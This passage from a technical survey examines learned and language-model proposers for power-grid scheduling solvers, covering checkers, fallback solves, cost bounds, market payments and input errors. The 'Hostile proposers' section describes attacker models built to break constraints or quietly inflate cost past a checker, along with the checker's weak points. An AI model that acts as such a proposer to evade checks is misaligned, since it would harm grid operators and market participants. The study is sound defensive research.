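A proposal can also slow the solver without breaking any limit. When Wang and colleagues fixed 10% of decisions at random, the solver took 2.6 times as long as it did unaided. Pramita and O'Sullivan measured a similar effect with a policy trained only by trial and error. When they used its proposal only as a starting schedule, the solver was 1.2 times faster, and the resulting schedules cost 0.12% more than the best known ones. When they also fixed the 5% of decisions about which the policy was confident, the solver took about 1.7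 times as long as it did unaided, and the extra cost rose to 2.1%.

An average can hide this sort of delay. In one of Chen's comparisons, Gurobi with a starting schedule was 24% faster on average than CPLEX without one. But its slowest run took 1,285 seconds, compared with 1,177 for CPLEX, and its fourth slowest took 1,005 seconds, compared with 841. With a 1,200-second limit, an operator would have missed the deadline twice using Gurobi and never using CPLEX. The starting schedule may not have caused the slower runs, since the solvers also differ.

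The assisted attempt therefore needs a fixed cut-off, which depends on how long the fallback takes. With a 20-minute window and a 15-minute full solve, the operator has to abandon the attempt at minute 5, however promising it looks. Any retries must fit within the same five minutes.

### Running the fallback from the start

The operator can avoid the cut-off by starting both solves at once. *On Dynamic Graph Algorithms with Predictions* (2023) describes the general technique of running an algorithm that uses predictions alongside one that does not, and stopping when either finishes. This takes as long as the faster algorithm on two machines, or about twice that on a single machine that alternates between them. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) defines *robustness* as a limit on how badly an algorithm can perform even with arbitrarily bad predictions, and running both solves provides such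 a limit for running time.

In the 20-minute example, the full solve now finishes at minute 15 whatever the proposer does. It could take up to 20 minutes and still finish in time, compared with 16 if it started after a 4-minute attempt. A 25-minute solve would miss the deadline even with a parallel start.

MISO and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a prototype of this kind, called HIPPO. It runs several full solves in parallel with faster methods that fix decisions or leave out constraints. A master program keeps the cheapest schedule from any of them and the best lower bound, and stops everything when the gap between the two reaches 0.1%. The bound comes from solves of the full problem, so it remains valid even if the cheapest schedule comes from a method that fixes decisions. On 29 computing nodes, HIPPO was typically 2.6 times faster than MISO's production software at this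 step, and mostly more than five times faster on cases that had taken over 2,000 seconds. This approach needs extra hardware, and parallel solves that read the same corrupt input will all fail.

Operators also have procedures for days when the full solve is too slow. ERCOT starts its day-ahead run at 10:00 and must post the results by 13:30. If performance is poor, it can check fewer possible outages, keeping where possible those on high-voltage equipment and those that have recently limited the schedule. With management approval, it can also abandon the market run or post the results late, though they should be out by 19:00. If it abandons the run, an hourly reliability process replaces the day-ahead one. In Europe, the Hungarian power exchange HUPX (2025) lists measures that the exchanges may use for up to eight months, including dropping two complex order types and removing the limits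 on how fast flows on direct-current cables may change.

These measures affect safety differently. Dropping a type of order restricts what companies can trade, but the schedule still has to respect every physical limit. Checking fewer outages or removing the cable limits is constraint pruning by hand, so the operator has to test the schedule against the omitted constraints, or the fallback will guarantee less than the method it replaces.

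Results must also be delivered by the deadline. On 7 October 2025, preliminary European results came an hour late, with a warning that the markets might have to clear separately. The Market Coupling Steering Committee (2025) reports that the algorithm had produced unexpected negative volumes, which one exchange's trading system could not accept. The exchanges completed the session a few minutes after the warning.

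### Accepting the first steps of a plan

So far the proposer has helped with a single large solve. Some controllers instead solve a new problem from the current situation at every step and carry out only the first action of each solution. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a proposer to skip some of these solves. The method borrows from speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts several words and a larger one checks them together.

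At each state s, the controller does the following:

1. The proposer drafts the next K actions.
2. The checker simulates them in order and stops at the first one that breaks a constraint.
3. For each feasible beginning of the draft, or prefix, the controller adds the cost of those actions, g, to an estimate of the cost of everything afterwards. It accepts the longest prefix for which g + V̂(s′) ≤ V̂(s) + τV̂(s).
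4. If a prefix passes, the controller carries out all of it. Otherwise it calls the solver, checks the solver's action and carries out that one.
5. It starts again from the state it has reached.

Here V(s) is the cost if the solver makes every decision from state s to the end, and V̂(s) is an estimate of that cost. s′ is the state at the end of the prefix, and τ is a tolerance that the operator chooses.

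Suppose the estimated remaining cost is $10,000 and the tolerance is 4%, so the limit is $10,400. A model drafts four hours of a schedule, but the fourth is unusable because it would stop a generator before its minimum running time is up. The first three hours would cost $3,300 and leave an estimated $7,300 in later costs, for a total of $10,600, which is over the limit. The first two would cost $2,100 and leave an estimated $8,100, for a total of $10,200, which is within it. The controller therefore carries out the first two hours and then gets a new draft from the model.

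### The bound on extra cost

The cost test limits the extra cost of a whole run. Assume first that the estimates are exact. An accepted prefix that leads from state sᵢ to state sᵢ₊₁ then satisfies

gᵢ ≤ V(sᵢ) − V(sᵢ₊₁) + τV(sᵢ).

When the solver acts, its cost over the step equals V at the start minus V at the end, if it plans to the same final hour as before. If the final hour changes, the cost differs from this amount by a slack term ρ.

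Adding up all the steps of a run cancels most of the values, because each segment starts where the last one ended. If the remaining cost falls from $10,000 to $8,100, then to $4,000 and finally to zero, the sum is

(10,000 − 8,100) + (8,100 − 4,000) + (4,000 − 0) = $10,000.

This is a telescoping sum, so only the value at the start of the run is left, which is exactly what the solver's own schedule would have cost. The extra cost is therefore at most the sum of the tolerances, plus any slack. If all three segments were accepted prefixes, the tolerances would add up to 0.04 × (10,000 + 8,100 + 4,000) = $884, or 8.8% of the solver's cost. The total can be much more than 4% because the controller applies the 4% tolerance again to each prefix.

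Now suppose each estimate may be wrong by up to ε. An estimate that is too high at the start lets through up to ε of extra cost, and one that is too low at the end lets through another ε. The tolerance is a share of the first estimate, so it may be too large by τε. Each accepted prefix therefore adds at most (2 + τ)ε, and with n accepted prefixes

extra cost ≤ τ × (sum of V(sᵢ) over accepted prefixes) + (2 + τ)εn + (sum of ρ).

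The error counts once per prefix because the test uses the estimate only at the prefix's two ends and gets the costs in between by simulating the actions. With ε at $100, three prefixes that cover 24 hours add at most $612. Accepting the same 24 hours one at a time could add $4,896.

### Tests on a battery

The first test ran a household battery for 24 hours, with each draft schedule covering four hours. Zhou and colleagues used six language models with no training for the task and one policy trained by trial and error. Each controlled the battery directly, then with its drafts checked first. Extra cost is measured relative to calling the solver every hour.

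| Proposer | Direct runs that broke a constraint | Extra cost, direct | Extra cost, checked | Solver calls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0% | 42% | 6.8% | 68% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0% | 35% | 6.1% | 70% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0% | 35% | 3.2% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0% | 36% | 9.4% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 100% | not comparable | 2.0% | 53% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 98% | not comparable | 3.2% | 67% |
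| Policy trained by trial and error | 0% | 50% | 7.4% | not given |

When the feasibility check was used, no run broke a constraint. The 12-billion-parameter model is the clearest case. It was unusable by itself, but with the check it allowed the controller to skip two-thirds of the solver calls. The length of the prefixes that passed the check predicted how many calls a model saved, while model size did not.

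Feasibility alone was a poor guide to cost. With a simple forecast as the proposer, accepting every feasible draft raised the cost by 44.5%. The cost test with a learned estimate cut the increase to 0.6% and still avoided 60% of the calls. A stricter version that allowed for the estimate's uncertainty cut the increase to 0.02% but avoided only 37% of them.

Accepting part of a draft also worked better than accepting all or nothing. With the same neural network as the proposer, full plans added 2.3% to the cost and prefixes added 0.8%, although prefixes relied more on the solver.

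The solver's cost is not always a demanding benchmark. In a test on 18 days from a different season, a learned proposer's schedules, with the check in place, cost less than the solver's on 15 days and 13.7% less on average. The solver replanned every hour and its plans could be short-sighted, so a run that cost only slightly more than the solver's was not necessarily close to the cheapest possible.

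### Tests on unit commitment

In the second test, a 48-step unit commitment problem, each solver call took a lot of computation. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters proposed which generators to switch on or off. Over 50 runs, the average speed-up was 2.96 times and the smallest was 1.51. Total computing time fell by a factor of 2.02, which is the better figure for estimating computing bills because a few very large speed-ups raise the average. The schedules cost 2.1% more on average and 15.5% more in the worst run.

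A proposer that left every generator as it was did nearly as well as the language model. It reduced total time by a factor of 1.79, with an average extra cost of 1.5% and a worst case of 1.8%. Its tolerance was 4%, while the language model's was 15%. When both had 4%, the language model reduced total time by a factor of 1.85, so most of the benefit came from skipping solves rather than from the model.

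Using the language model's proposal as a warm start slowed the solver to 0.91 times its speed without a proposal. The solver still had to do a full solve at every step.

The totals also give some evidence that the solver is left with the harder cases. The language model avoided 64% of the calls. If the remaining calls had been of average length, the run would have been about 2.7 times faster overall, not 2.02. The remaining calls must therefore have taken about 1.4 times as long as the average call in an unassisted run. With the do-nothing proposer, the figure is about 1.5. (Part of this could have another cause, for example if more of the remaining calls came early in the run, with more hours left to plan.)

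### Hostile proposers

Zhou and colleagues also built attackers that knew the checker, the cost estimate and the solver. One attacker, which tried to break constraints as badly as possible, succeeded in every battery and unit commitment run where drafts were used directly, but never when the controller checked them first. The controller rejected every draft and called the solver instead, so the attack removed the whole time saving, and an operator who relied on that saving to meet a deadline would have been late at every step.

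Other attackers kept to the constraints and tried to raise the cost. For the battery, a neural network trained for this purpose raised the cost by 57% when it had direct control. Behind the check, the average was 1.4%, and 99% of the accepted prefixes stayed within the cost allowance. On unit commitment, an attacker with no restriction on cost did better. None of its accepted prefixes stayed within the nominal allowance, though it still broke no constraint. (Zhou and colleagues did not try the trained attacker there, and they give no figure for how much the unrestricted one cost.)

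### The assumptions behind the method

The proof that no constraint is broken assumes that the solver can find a feasible action at every state a run may reach. Checking a draft one step at a time does not ensure this, because a prefix can pass every check and still leave too little capacity for the evening peak. A designer can prevent this by letting the controller carry out a prefix only after a complete feasible schedule has been found for the remaining hours. That schedule can be expensive to run, since it serves only as a fallback. Some flight-control systems store a backup command for a similar reason.

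The assumption also doesn't cover time. At any step, the controller may have to wait for a draft, a check and then a full solve. Drafting and checking took only about 2% of the computing time in the unit commitment test, so the longest step is a little longer than it would be without a proposer. Prefix acceptance reduces total computing but not the time an operator must reserve for each step. It also helps little in a day-ahead auction that solves the whole day at once, because there are no repeated solves to skip.

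The second assumption is that the checker tests the modelled constraints exactly. In a battery test, Zhou and colleagues added errors of up to 20% of the battery's range to the checker's prediction of the next state. No violation got through, and the share of calls avoided fell from 64% to 45%. This is encouraging, but they report no test that combined such errors with a hostile proposer, which could propose actions just beyond a limit.

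The third assumption concerns the cost estimate. A neural network predicts a range for the remaining cost. In a method called conformal calibration, the designers compare these predictions with the solver's actual costs in held-out runs and widen the range until it covers a chosen share of them. The stricter cost test uses the unfavourable bound of the range at both the start and the end of a prefix. For the battery, a range calibrated for 90% contained the true cost in 90.0% of 408 new states.

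A guarantee for a whole run has to cover every state at which the estimate matters, and a 24-hour run can have 25 of them. To be 90% sure that all 25 are within range, the designer can allow each a failure rate of only 0.4%, not 10%. The reported calibration results are for 80% and 90% ranges, so they do not test reliability at this stricter level.

The states used for calibration must also resemble those in service. They came from runs in which the solver made the decisions, but an accepted prefix may lead to states that the solver would have avoided. The test also selects for states whose remaining cost the network underestimates, because a prefix that ends in one passes more easily. A hostile proposer can look for such states, which may be how the unrestricted attacker exceeded its allowance. Errors in the estimate can make a run expensive, but they cannot cause an infeasible action to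 be accepted, because the feasibility check never uses the estimate.

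## How proposals change schedules, prices and payments after passing the check

A feasibility check and a cost limit usually leave many acceptable schedules. The operator can carry out only one, and a learned proposal can influence which one. This is residual influence, an effect that remains even after the proposal has passed every check. It matters to power station owners because the schedule determines which of them sell power and at what price.

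Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs describe in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* how US markets turn a schedule into payments. The operator chooses the schedule, then runs a separate pricing calculation. The standard method fixes every on-off decision as scheduled, solves the remaining linear program and uses its dual values as prices. Generators at the same point on the network receive the same price. If a scheduled generator's revenue does not cover its offered costs, the operator pays it the difference, called a make-whole payment. A different schedule can change a company's income by turning its plant on or off, or by changing the prices that all plants receive.

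### Ties between optimal schedules

Eldridge and colleagues give an example with 15 generators and one hour of demand:

| Units | Possible output of each | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Anything from 0 to 25 MW | $10 |
| Five | Either 0 or 25 MW | $15 |
| Five | Anything from 0 to 25 MW | $25 |

Demand is 225 MW plus a tiny extra amount. In the cheapest schedule, the five $10 units supply 125 MW, four of the $15 units supply 100 MW and a $25 unit supplies the tiny remainder, for a total of $2,750. Running the fifth $15 unit would add $125, because cheaper units would have to be turned down. Any of the five $15 units could stay off, so five schedules are optimal, each with a gap of zero.

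One more megawatt would come from a $25 unit, so the standard price is $25. Each scheduled $15 unit earns (25 − 15) × 25 = $250, and the fifth $15 unit, which is unscheduled, earns nothing. Replacing one of the four with the fifth moves $250 from one owner to another. The total cost, the price and the customers' bill stay the same, so an operator who looks only at those figures would not notice the swap.

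If a warm start contains four of these units, the solver takes it as the incumbent, and switching to another schedule of the same cost would not improve the objective. If a model proposed the same four units every hour for a year, each of their owners would earn $2.19 million and the fifth owner would earn nothing. Choosing the four by lot each hour would give each of the five owners about $1.75 million.

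The effect depends on how the market sets its price. Suppose the pricing calculation lets the fifth $15 unit be partly on. An extra megawatt then costs $15, so the price is $15. The $15 units break even whether they run or not, so choosing which of them run doesn't change any unit's profit. The $25 unit needs a tiny make-whole payment. But this way of setting the price reduces what customers pay from $5,625 to $3,375, and what each $10 unit earns from $375 to $125.

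Like schedules, prices can tie. At a demand of exactly 225 MW, one more megawatt would cost $25, but one less would save only $10, because the $15 units cannot be turned down. Any price from $10 to $25 would be a valid dual price, and the result would depend on which one the solver returned. Eldridge and colleagues add the tiny extra demand to avoid this.

Exact ties are probably uncommon in a real market, except between identical plants. *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018) searched a PJM case with 1,011 generators and found one schedule that tied with the first optimal one. Both schedules gave the same prices.

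### Stopping at a permitted gap

A gap tolerance leaves the proposer much more room to choose the schedule. If a learned schedule is already within the tolerance, the solver can return it unchanged as soon as the lower bound is high enough to prove this.

The same search of the PJM case collected 100 schedules within 0.1% of the minimum cost, the tolerance that MISO used. The cheapest schedule cost $29.49 million, and the most expensive cost $28,324 more. But under standard pricing, total energy payments ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million, a difference of $7.7 million, or about 270 times the difference in cost. The true range may be wider, because most of the schedules came from continuing one search without trying to find varied schedules.

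Most of the change in payments came from changes in prices. Eldridge and colleagues compare the cheapest schedule with one that cost $1,469 more, in which nine generators ran at different hours. Profits changed by less than $800 for each of the five generators they list, but the price at 18:00 rose from $59.42 to $62.58 per MWh. At this system's peak demand of 93,800 MW, customers pay generators an extra $93,800 for each hour that the price is $1 per MWh higher.

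Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, had found the same sensitivity in ISO New England data that included the actual offers of 276 generating units. In a simplified model without a network, the solver's first schedule cost $398 more than the minimum of $8.07 million, a gap of about 0.005%. The price in one hour was $114.95 under that schedule, compared with $59.72 under the optimal one. Two units with identical offers and technical limits had the same schedule in the optimal solution, but different schedules in all five solutions the solver found before it.

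They also report that, with make-whole payments, no unit's profit in that first schedule changed by more than $0.02 per megawatt-hour. This is hard to reconcile with the higher price. At the average load their totals imply, about 12,500 MW, that price would add almost $700,000 to generators' revenue in that hour, or more than $2 for each megawatt-hour sold that day. The fuller model in the same paper is therefore better evidence about profits.

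That model includes the network, several types of reserve and bids from buyers, and maximizes total surplus, meaning the value to buyers minus the cost of generation. The solver found 38 schedules before it reached the best one. The published table labels its gaps as percentages, but they are fractions. The gaps below are recalculated from each schedule's total surplus. The last two columns show how far each unit's profit per megawatt-hour, after make-whole payments, was from its profit in the best schedule.

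| Schedule | Surplus lost | Gap | Mean change in profit | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $130,141 | 1.2% | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 17 | $13,987 | 0.129% | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 20 | $6,768 | 0.062% | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| 31 | $306 | 0.003% | $0.01 | $0.73 |
| 34 | $111 | 0.001% | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38 | $0.09 | 0.0000008% | $0.01 | $0.07 |

Profits did not move steadily closer to their optimal values as the gap shrank. Schedule 34 was about 126 times closer to the best surplus than schedule 17, but its mean change in profit was more than six times as large. Make-whole payments reduce the differences somewhat, because a plant that barely covers its costs ends up with about zero profit whether it runs or not. They do not compensate a profitable plant for income it loses when the price falls.

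These results cover single days, and the gains and losses might cancel out over time. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012) tested this in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?* by simulating a year of the New England system with gap tolerances of 1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and zero. The gains and losses did not cancel out for some generators. One earned $8.1 million in the optimal schedules, $7.3 million with a 1% tolerance and $13.9 million with 0.01%. Another produced nearly the same amount of energy on a single day but lost $234,000 because the price in one hour was $60 instead of $502.

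Differences can persist because a plant that is running today is more likely to run tomorrow. They also affected some owners more than others. Profits varied more for flexible plants, which can start quickly and run for short periods. Congestion costs varied by more than $400 per megawatt-hour in the Connecticut zone, but by about $33 in the other zones. However, 105 generators either ran identically in all four simulations or never ran. The study reused one day's offers for the whole year, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show what particular companies gained or lost.

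### Stopping at a time limit

When a solver runs out of time, it returns the best schedule it has found, which can depend heavily on where it started. Pramita and O'Sullivan come closest to testing this directly with learned proposals. In their 100-second warm-start runs, schedules found by starting from the policy that only imitated past solutions cost on average 1.50% more than the best known ones, and 44.6% more in the worst case. With the practised policy, the average was 0.07%. The problem and the solver's settings were the same, so changing the learned model was enough to change some of the schedules. Pramita and O'Sullivan report the costs but not the prices or payments.

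Given enough time, the solver may reach the same solution with or without a learned start, as it did in *Unit Commitment Predictor With a Performance Guarantee* when there was no time limit. The proposer will therefore probably have more influence on hard days, when the solver is most likely to run out of time. A limit in seconds also makes the result depend on the computer's speed, so repeating a run may not reproduce its schedule.

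### Local optima in alternating-current problems

With the full alternating-current equations, the starting point can affect the result even if the solver has unlimited time, because a local solver can stop at any of several local minima. In the earlier example of a plant with two permitted output ranges, the starting point determined whether the plant sold 10 MW or 60 MW. Both outputs would pass a check of the equations and limits.

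Some methods use this effect to find cheaper solutions. *An Iterative Approach to Finding Global Solutions of AC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) uses a related problem to find a second starting point, then runs the solver again. One round was enough to find the global optimum for most test cases. In *A New Perspective on Optimal Power Flow* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues also found several solutions by changing the initial sequence given to their algorithm.

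It is less clear how often ordinary starting points lead to different results on realistic networks. In *Not All Warm Starts Help*, Taheri and Molzahn (2026) tested 18 networks with up to 30,000 nodes. Every warm-started run that finished gave the same cost as the run without a warm start. However, most of the starting points came from the solution to the run without a warm start, so the solver was unlikely to reach a different one. Equal costs also do not prove that the settings were identical, as they note.

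Their tests also showed that a starting point can prevent the solver from finishing. Almost a third of the runs failed when they supplied values for only some of the variables, along with dual information for those variables. When a run fails this way, the proposer affects the outcome by triggering the fallback.

*HPC-Enabled Generator Importance Assessment for RTO-Scale Resource Adequacy Planning* (2026) compared several starting conditions on a case with 70,000 nodes. The costs differed by at most 0.048% on average and diverged in only 18 scenarios. Large cost differences therefore seem rare, but the New England results are a reason to measure prices as well.

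*General Revenue Adequacy Conditions for Energy Transport Networks* (2026) proves that prices at a local optimum still bring in enough money to cover what the market has to pay out, under certain conditions, one of which is that no voltage is at its lower limit. This protects the market as a whole, but the plant in the example may still sell 10 MW instead of 60 MW.

### Prices that depend less on the schedule

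Eldridge and colleagues compared four ways of calculating prices. They measured payment redistribution, the sum of the absolute changes in every generator's profit and in the consumers' surplus, relative to the optimal schedule. Moving $250 from one owner to another gives a redistribution of $500, because both the gain and the loss are counted. They used 164 schedules for versions of a 96-generator reliability test system and 71 for versions of the PJM system, all within 0.1% of the best known cost.

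| Pricing calculation | Mean redistribution, reliability test system | Mean redistribution, PJM cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: on-off decisions fixed as scheduled | 10.1% of cost | 0.80% |
| Partial relaxation: scheduled units may be partly on | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Tight relaxation: all units may be partly on | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| Loose relaxation: as above, with weaker constraints | 2.28% | 0.02% |

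Prices from the tight and loose relaxations don't depend on which schedule the solver chose. The tight relaxation has extra constraints that rule out many fractional schedules but none that the generators could follow, so its cost is closer to that of a real schedule.

For any relaxation of this type, Eldridge and colleagues prove that

payment redistribution ≤ 2(z − z_LB) + 4(z − z_R).

Here z is the cost of the chosen schedule, z_LB is the solver's lower bound and z_R is the cost of the relaxation that sets the prices. The first difference is the solver's gap, and the second is the integrality gap, which comes from allowing units to be partly on.

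The proof uses each generator's lost opportunity cost, which is the most profit it could have earned at the posted prices by choosing its own schedule, minus its actual profit. Let R be the total that customers pay for energy, and let L be R minus the sum of the generators' best possible profits. L is the lower bound on cost derived from the prices, as in the two-generator dispatch example. (This version omits the full proof's term for network and reserve constraints.) The generators' actual profits before make-whole payments add up to R − z, and their best possible profits add up to R − L, so their lost opportunity costs add up to z − L.

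A make-whole payment covers at most a generator's lost opportunity cost. After it, the generator's profit is still no higher than its best possible profit, and it falls short of this by at most the lost opportunity cost. The prices are the same for both schedules, so the best possible profits are too. When the operator moves from the cheapest schedule, with cost z\*, to the chosen one, the changes in profit therefore add up to at most (z − L) + (z\* − L). A similar argument gives the same limit for the change in consumer surplus. Adding the two gives

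2(z − L) + 2(z\* − L) = 2(z − z\*) + 4(z\* − L).

The operator usually doesn't know z\* or L, so the published bound replaces them with quantities that the solver has already calculated.

In the 15-generator example, a price of $25 gives R = $5,625 and best possible profits of $3,125, so L is $2,500. The schedule is optimal, so only the second term remains, and the limit is 4 × ($2,750 − $2,500) = $1,000. The actual redistribution is $500. At a price of $15, L is $2,750 and the limit is zero.

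The proof does not depend on how the schedule was found, so the bound also holds for every learned proposer, including a hostile one. The bound requires a lower bound for the original problem, not for one in which the proposer has fixed decisions, and it is useful only if the relaxation is tight. On the reliability test system, the tight relaxation had an average integrality gap of 0.28%, which with a solver gap of 0.1% makes the bound 1.32% of cost. The loose relaxation's integrality gap averaged about 30%, which makes the bound about 120% of cost. In the tests, redistribution under the tight relaxation was at most about a tenth of its bound.

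Standard pricing has no such bound because its prices depend on the schedule. The partial relaxation also lacks one, and it did even worse than standard pricing on the reliability test system. MISO's pricing resembles the partial relaxation because it lets offline units set the price only in narrow circumstances.

### Whether a learned proposal is worse than a solver setting

These payment studies compared successive schedules from one solver run or changed the solver's stopping rule, and none used a learned proposal. There seems to be no published test of how learned warm starts affect payments. Studies have shown separately that a learned start can change the schedule and that small changes in the schedule can change payments substantially. A learned start can therefore probably change payments too, but the size of the effect and who would gain are unknown.

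A paired experiment could measure both. A researcher would solve each of several hundred market days without a proposal, with the previous day's schedule as the proposal, and with proposals from several separately trained copies of a model. The solver and stopping rule would stay the same, with a limit on computing steps instead of seconds. Running each version with several random seeds would show how much the results vary anyway. The researcher would then use the market's own rules to calculate prices and make-whole payments from every schedule. If one company's average gain with the learned proposals is clearly outside the variation between seeds, the model's proposals are benefiting that company. Each version should also carry its commitments from one day into the next, as the market does.

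Suppose a random choice leaves each of the five identical units off 20% of the time, and a model leaves one of them off 30% of the time. The experiment would need about 140 independent days to detect this difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. If the model left the same unit off every day, a week would be enough to show that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Even without learned proposals, results depend on arbitrary solver choices. Sioshansi and Tignor moved millions of dollars between owners by changing only the tolerance. If an operator runs two solvers side by side and takes the first acceptable answer, the schedule may depend on which solver is faster that day. For alternating-current problems, *Learning Warm-Start Points for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2019) describes operators as already starting from the previous solution, a standard flat profile or a linear approximation.

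A learned proposal could make the effect more systematic, though, because a model trained on past schedules is meant to learn which plants usually run, and a random seed contains no such information. Xavier and colleagues, for example, built partial warm starts from decisions on which more than 90% of past cases agreed. If past solves had chosen among the five units at random, each would have run 80% of the time, so the proposal would leave all five to the solver. If the old solver had always left off the last unit in the file, the proposal would include that pattern. The pattern would then persist even if the operator replaced the solver, although it came only from the file order, and each new set of schedules would reinforce it in the training data.

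Predictable choices may also be easier to exploit. In an appendix to the 2018 working paper by Eldridge and colleagues, the owners of the five $15 units can insist on running by offering power at zero cost and giving up any make-whole payment. If all five wait to be chosen, each expects to earn 4/5 × 250 = $200. An owner who insists while the others wait is certain to earn $250. If all five insist, the price falls to $10, each loses $125, and the total cost rises by $125. In the symmetric equilibrium, each owner insists with probability 0.83, so all five insist about 40% of the time. These payoffs imply an expected cost increase of 1.8%, although the paper gives 1.4%.

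That result assumes a random choice among the units that do not insist. If owners knew that a model always left off the same unit, that unit's owner would have the strongest reason to insist. An owner might also offer low prices for months until the model learned that its plant always runs, and then raise them. If the solver accepted the proposal without looking for alternatives, the owner could raise the cost by as much as the whole tolerance, about $29,500 a day in the PJM case. The owner would have to know the model well and be lucky with the rest of the schedule, and nobody appears to have tested the strategy.

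Many generator owners already decide when to run their units instead of leaving the choice to the grid operator. According to the working paper, units that owners had committed or scheduled in advance made up about 41% of offers in PJM and 78% of committed units in MISO. Some owners may do this for strategic reasons, but others do it because the market software models their plants poorly.

### Reducing the influence

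The operator can publish a rule for breaking exact ties. After the solver stops, a separate program could find units at the same place on the network with identical offers and technical limits, and draw lots between them. The feasibility check would then test the final schedule again. This would work in the 15-generator example whatever the proposer had suggested.

Putting the tie-breaker inside the solver is less reliable. If the operator adds a random amount of up to one cent per megawatt-hour to each unit's cost, the hourly cost of a 25 MW unit changes by at most 25 cents. But a tolerance of 0.1% on $2,750 is $2.75, so the solver can stop before the tie-breaker has any effect.

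Tighter gaps limit the extra cost but are a poor way to stabilize payments. When Sioshansi and Tignor reduced the tolerance from 1% to 0.01%, the largest change in a generator's annual profit rose from $2.1 million to $5.8 million, though the daily total for all generators became less variable in every quarter of the year. Even a gap of zero leaves ties between schedules of equal cost, and proving that the gap is zero may take more time than the operator has.

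Changing the pricing method directly reduces the effect of schedule choice on payments. In the 2018 PJM test, pricing from a tight relaxation gave total energy payments of $53.7 million for each of the 100 schedules, close to the $53.0 million average under standard pricing. The calculation also seems practical. *An Extended Integral Unit Commitment Formulation and an Iterative Algorithm* (2019) computed exact convex hull prices, which minimize total lost opportunity costs, for all its test cases within an hour, the time limit for MISO's day-ahead pricing run.

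Changing the pricing rule also affects lost opportunity costs. In the PJM test, about 43% of generators had some lost opportunity cost under the tight relaxation, meaning that they would have preferred a different schedule at the posted prices. Only 13% did under standard pricing, but the average amount was larger ($697 instead of $155). *Pricing Optimal Outcomes in Coupled and Non-Convex Markets* (2022) finds trade-offs between such measures and recommends balancing them. It also notes that many different sets of prices can reduce make-whole payments to zero, so a rule designed only to do that would need a way to choose among them.

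More responsive demand would also help. In Sioshansi and Tignor's simulations, the largest difference in the system-wide energy price fell from $130 to $26 per megawatt-hour when customers used 1% less electricity for every 10% rise in price. They also discuss leaving commitment decisions to plant owners, which would take the choice away from the operator's solver but make the plants harder to coordinate.

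An operator that keeps its current pricing can still run comparisons after the market closes, by solving a sample of days again without the proposal and adding up how much each company gained or lost. A single day is weak evidence, because two acceptable schedules can differ widely by chance. If a company gained from the proposal month after month, the operator would have reason to examine the model. Saving the proposals, random seeds and solver settings makes these comparisons possible, and the records would also help the operator answer a complaint from a company whose plant stayed off.

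## Errors in the data, forecasts and rules given to the checker

A checker compares a schedule with a model of the grid, so a wrong model can lead it to pass an unsafe schedule. This can happen even if the solver makes no rounding errors and the proposer works as intended. In the two-generator example, the checker passed an unsafe schedule because the capacity figure for unit A was outdated.

The risk bound for a whole run includes the state-estimation risk, Γ, which covers wrong estimates of the grid's current state, and the design-time risk, η, which covers wrong limits and missing rules. Neither term depends on how well the solver has been tested.

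### How each input can be wrong

A day-ahead solve uses hourly forecasts of demand, wind and sun, and its balance constraint makes supply equal to *forecast* demand. If customers use 105 MW instead of the expected 100, the extra 5 MW has to come from reserve. A forecast that is too high can also cause trouble, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltages.

In real time, the operator must also estimate the grid's current state from thousands of noisy readings. A conventional state estimator finds the voltages that best fit the readings under the power flow equations, and a reading that fits badly suggests a faulty meter. But if the data wrongly show a switch as closed, the estimator may fit the readings to a network with a connection that doesn't exist.

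Line ratings depend on the weather. Current heats a line and makes it sag towards the ground, while wind cools it. A rating calculated for a breezy day in March may be too high on a still afternoon in July.

The solver protects the grid only against the equipment failures on its list. Two lines on the same towers can fall in the same storm, but a list of single failures doesn't include that case.

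Finally, the usual linear approximation leaves out reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy but strongly affects voltage. Suppose a line can carry a combined 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and a schedule puts 95 MW of real power and 40 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power on it. The combined load is √(95² + 40²) ≈ 103 MVA, so the line is overloaded, but the linear model compares only the 95 MW with the limit.

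### When a learned model supplies an input

Any of these inputs can come from a trained model. A neural network may forecast demand or turn meter readings directly into an estimate of the grid's state. It can also serve as one of the solver's constraints.

This third use is attractive for limits that have no simple formula, such as whether generators will stay in step with one another after a fault. Engineers simulate many operating points, train a small network to separate the stable ones from the unstable ones, and write the network into the mixed-integer program. A typical unit in the network computes y = max(0, v), where v is a weighted sum of its inputs. If v always lies between −M and M, one yes-or-no variable s is enough to represent this exactly:

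y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ M × s, y ≤ v + M × (1 − s).

When s = 1, the constraints force y = v, and when s = 0, they force y = 0. The solver can then prove that a schedule passes the network's test, but passing the test doesn't prove that the schedule is stable.

Minimizing cost makes the network's errors more dangerous because it can lead the solver to select schedules that the network wrongly passes, much as a hostile proposer would. Suppose 1,000 unstable schedules are cheaper than the cheapest stable one, and the network wrongly passes 1% of them. About ten get through, and the solver picks the cheapest schedule that passes, so it will almost certainly return an unstable one even though the network is right 99% of the time.

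In all three uses, it is wrong to call the learned model "only a proposer". A component is only a proposer if replacing it with the worst possible version could not make the checker accept an action it now rejects. A worse forecast or stability network could make the checker accept such an action, so both belong to the trusted base.

The same network can forecast demand and propose the schedule. If it forecasts 90 MW when customers will need 100 MW, it will propose a schedule that supplies 90 MW. The schedule will pass the balance check because the checker compares supply with the same incorrect forecast.

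### Tracing inputs back to their source

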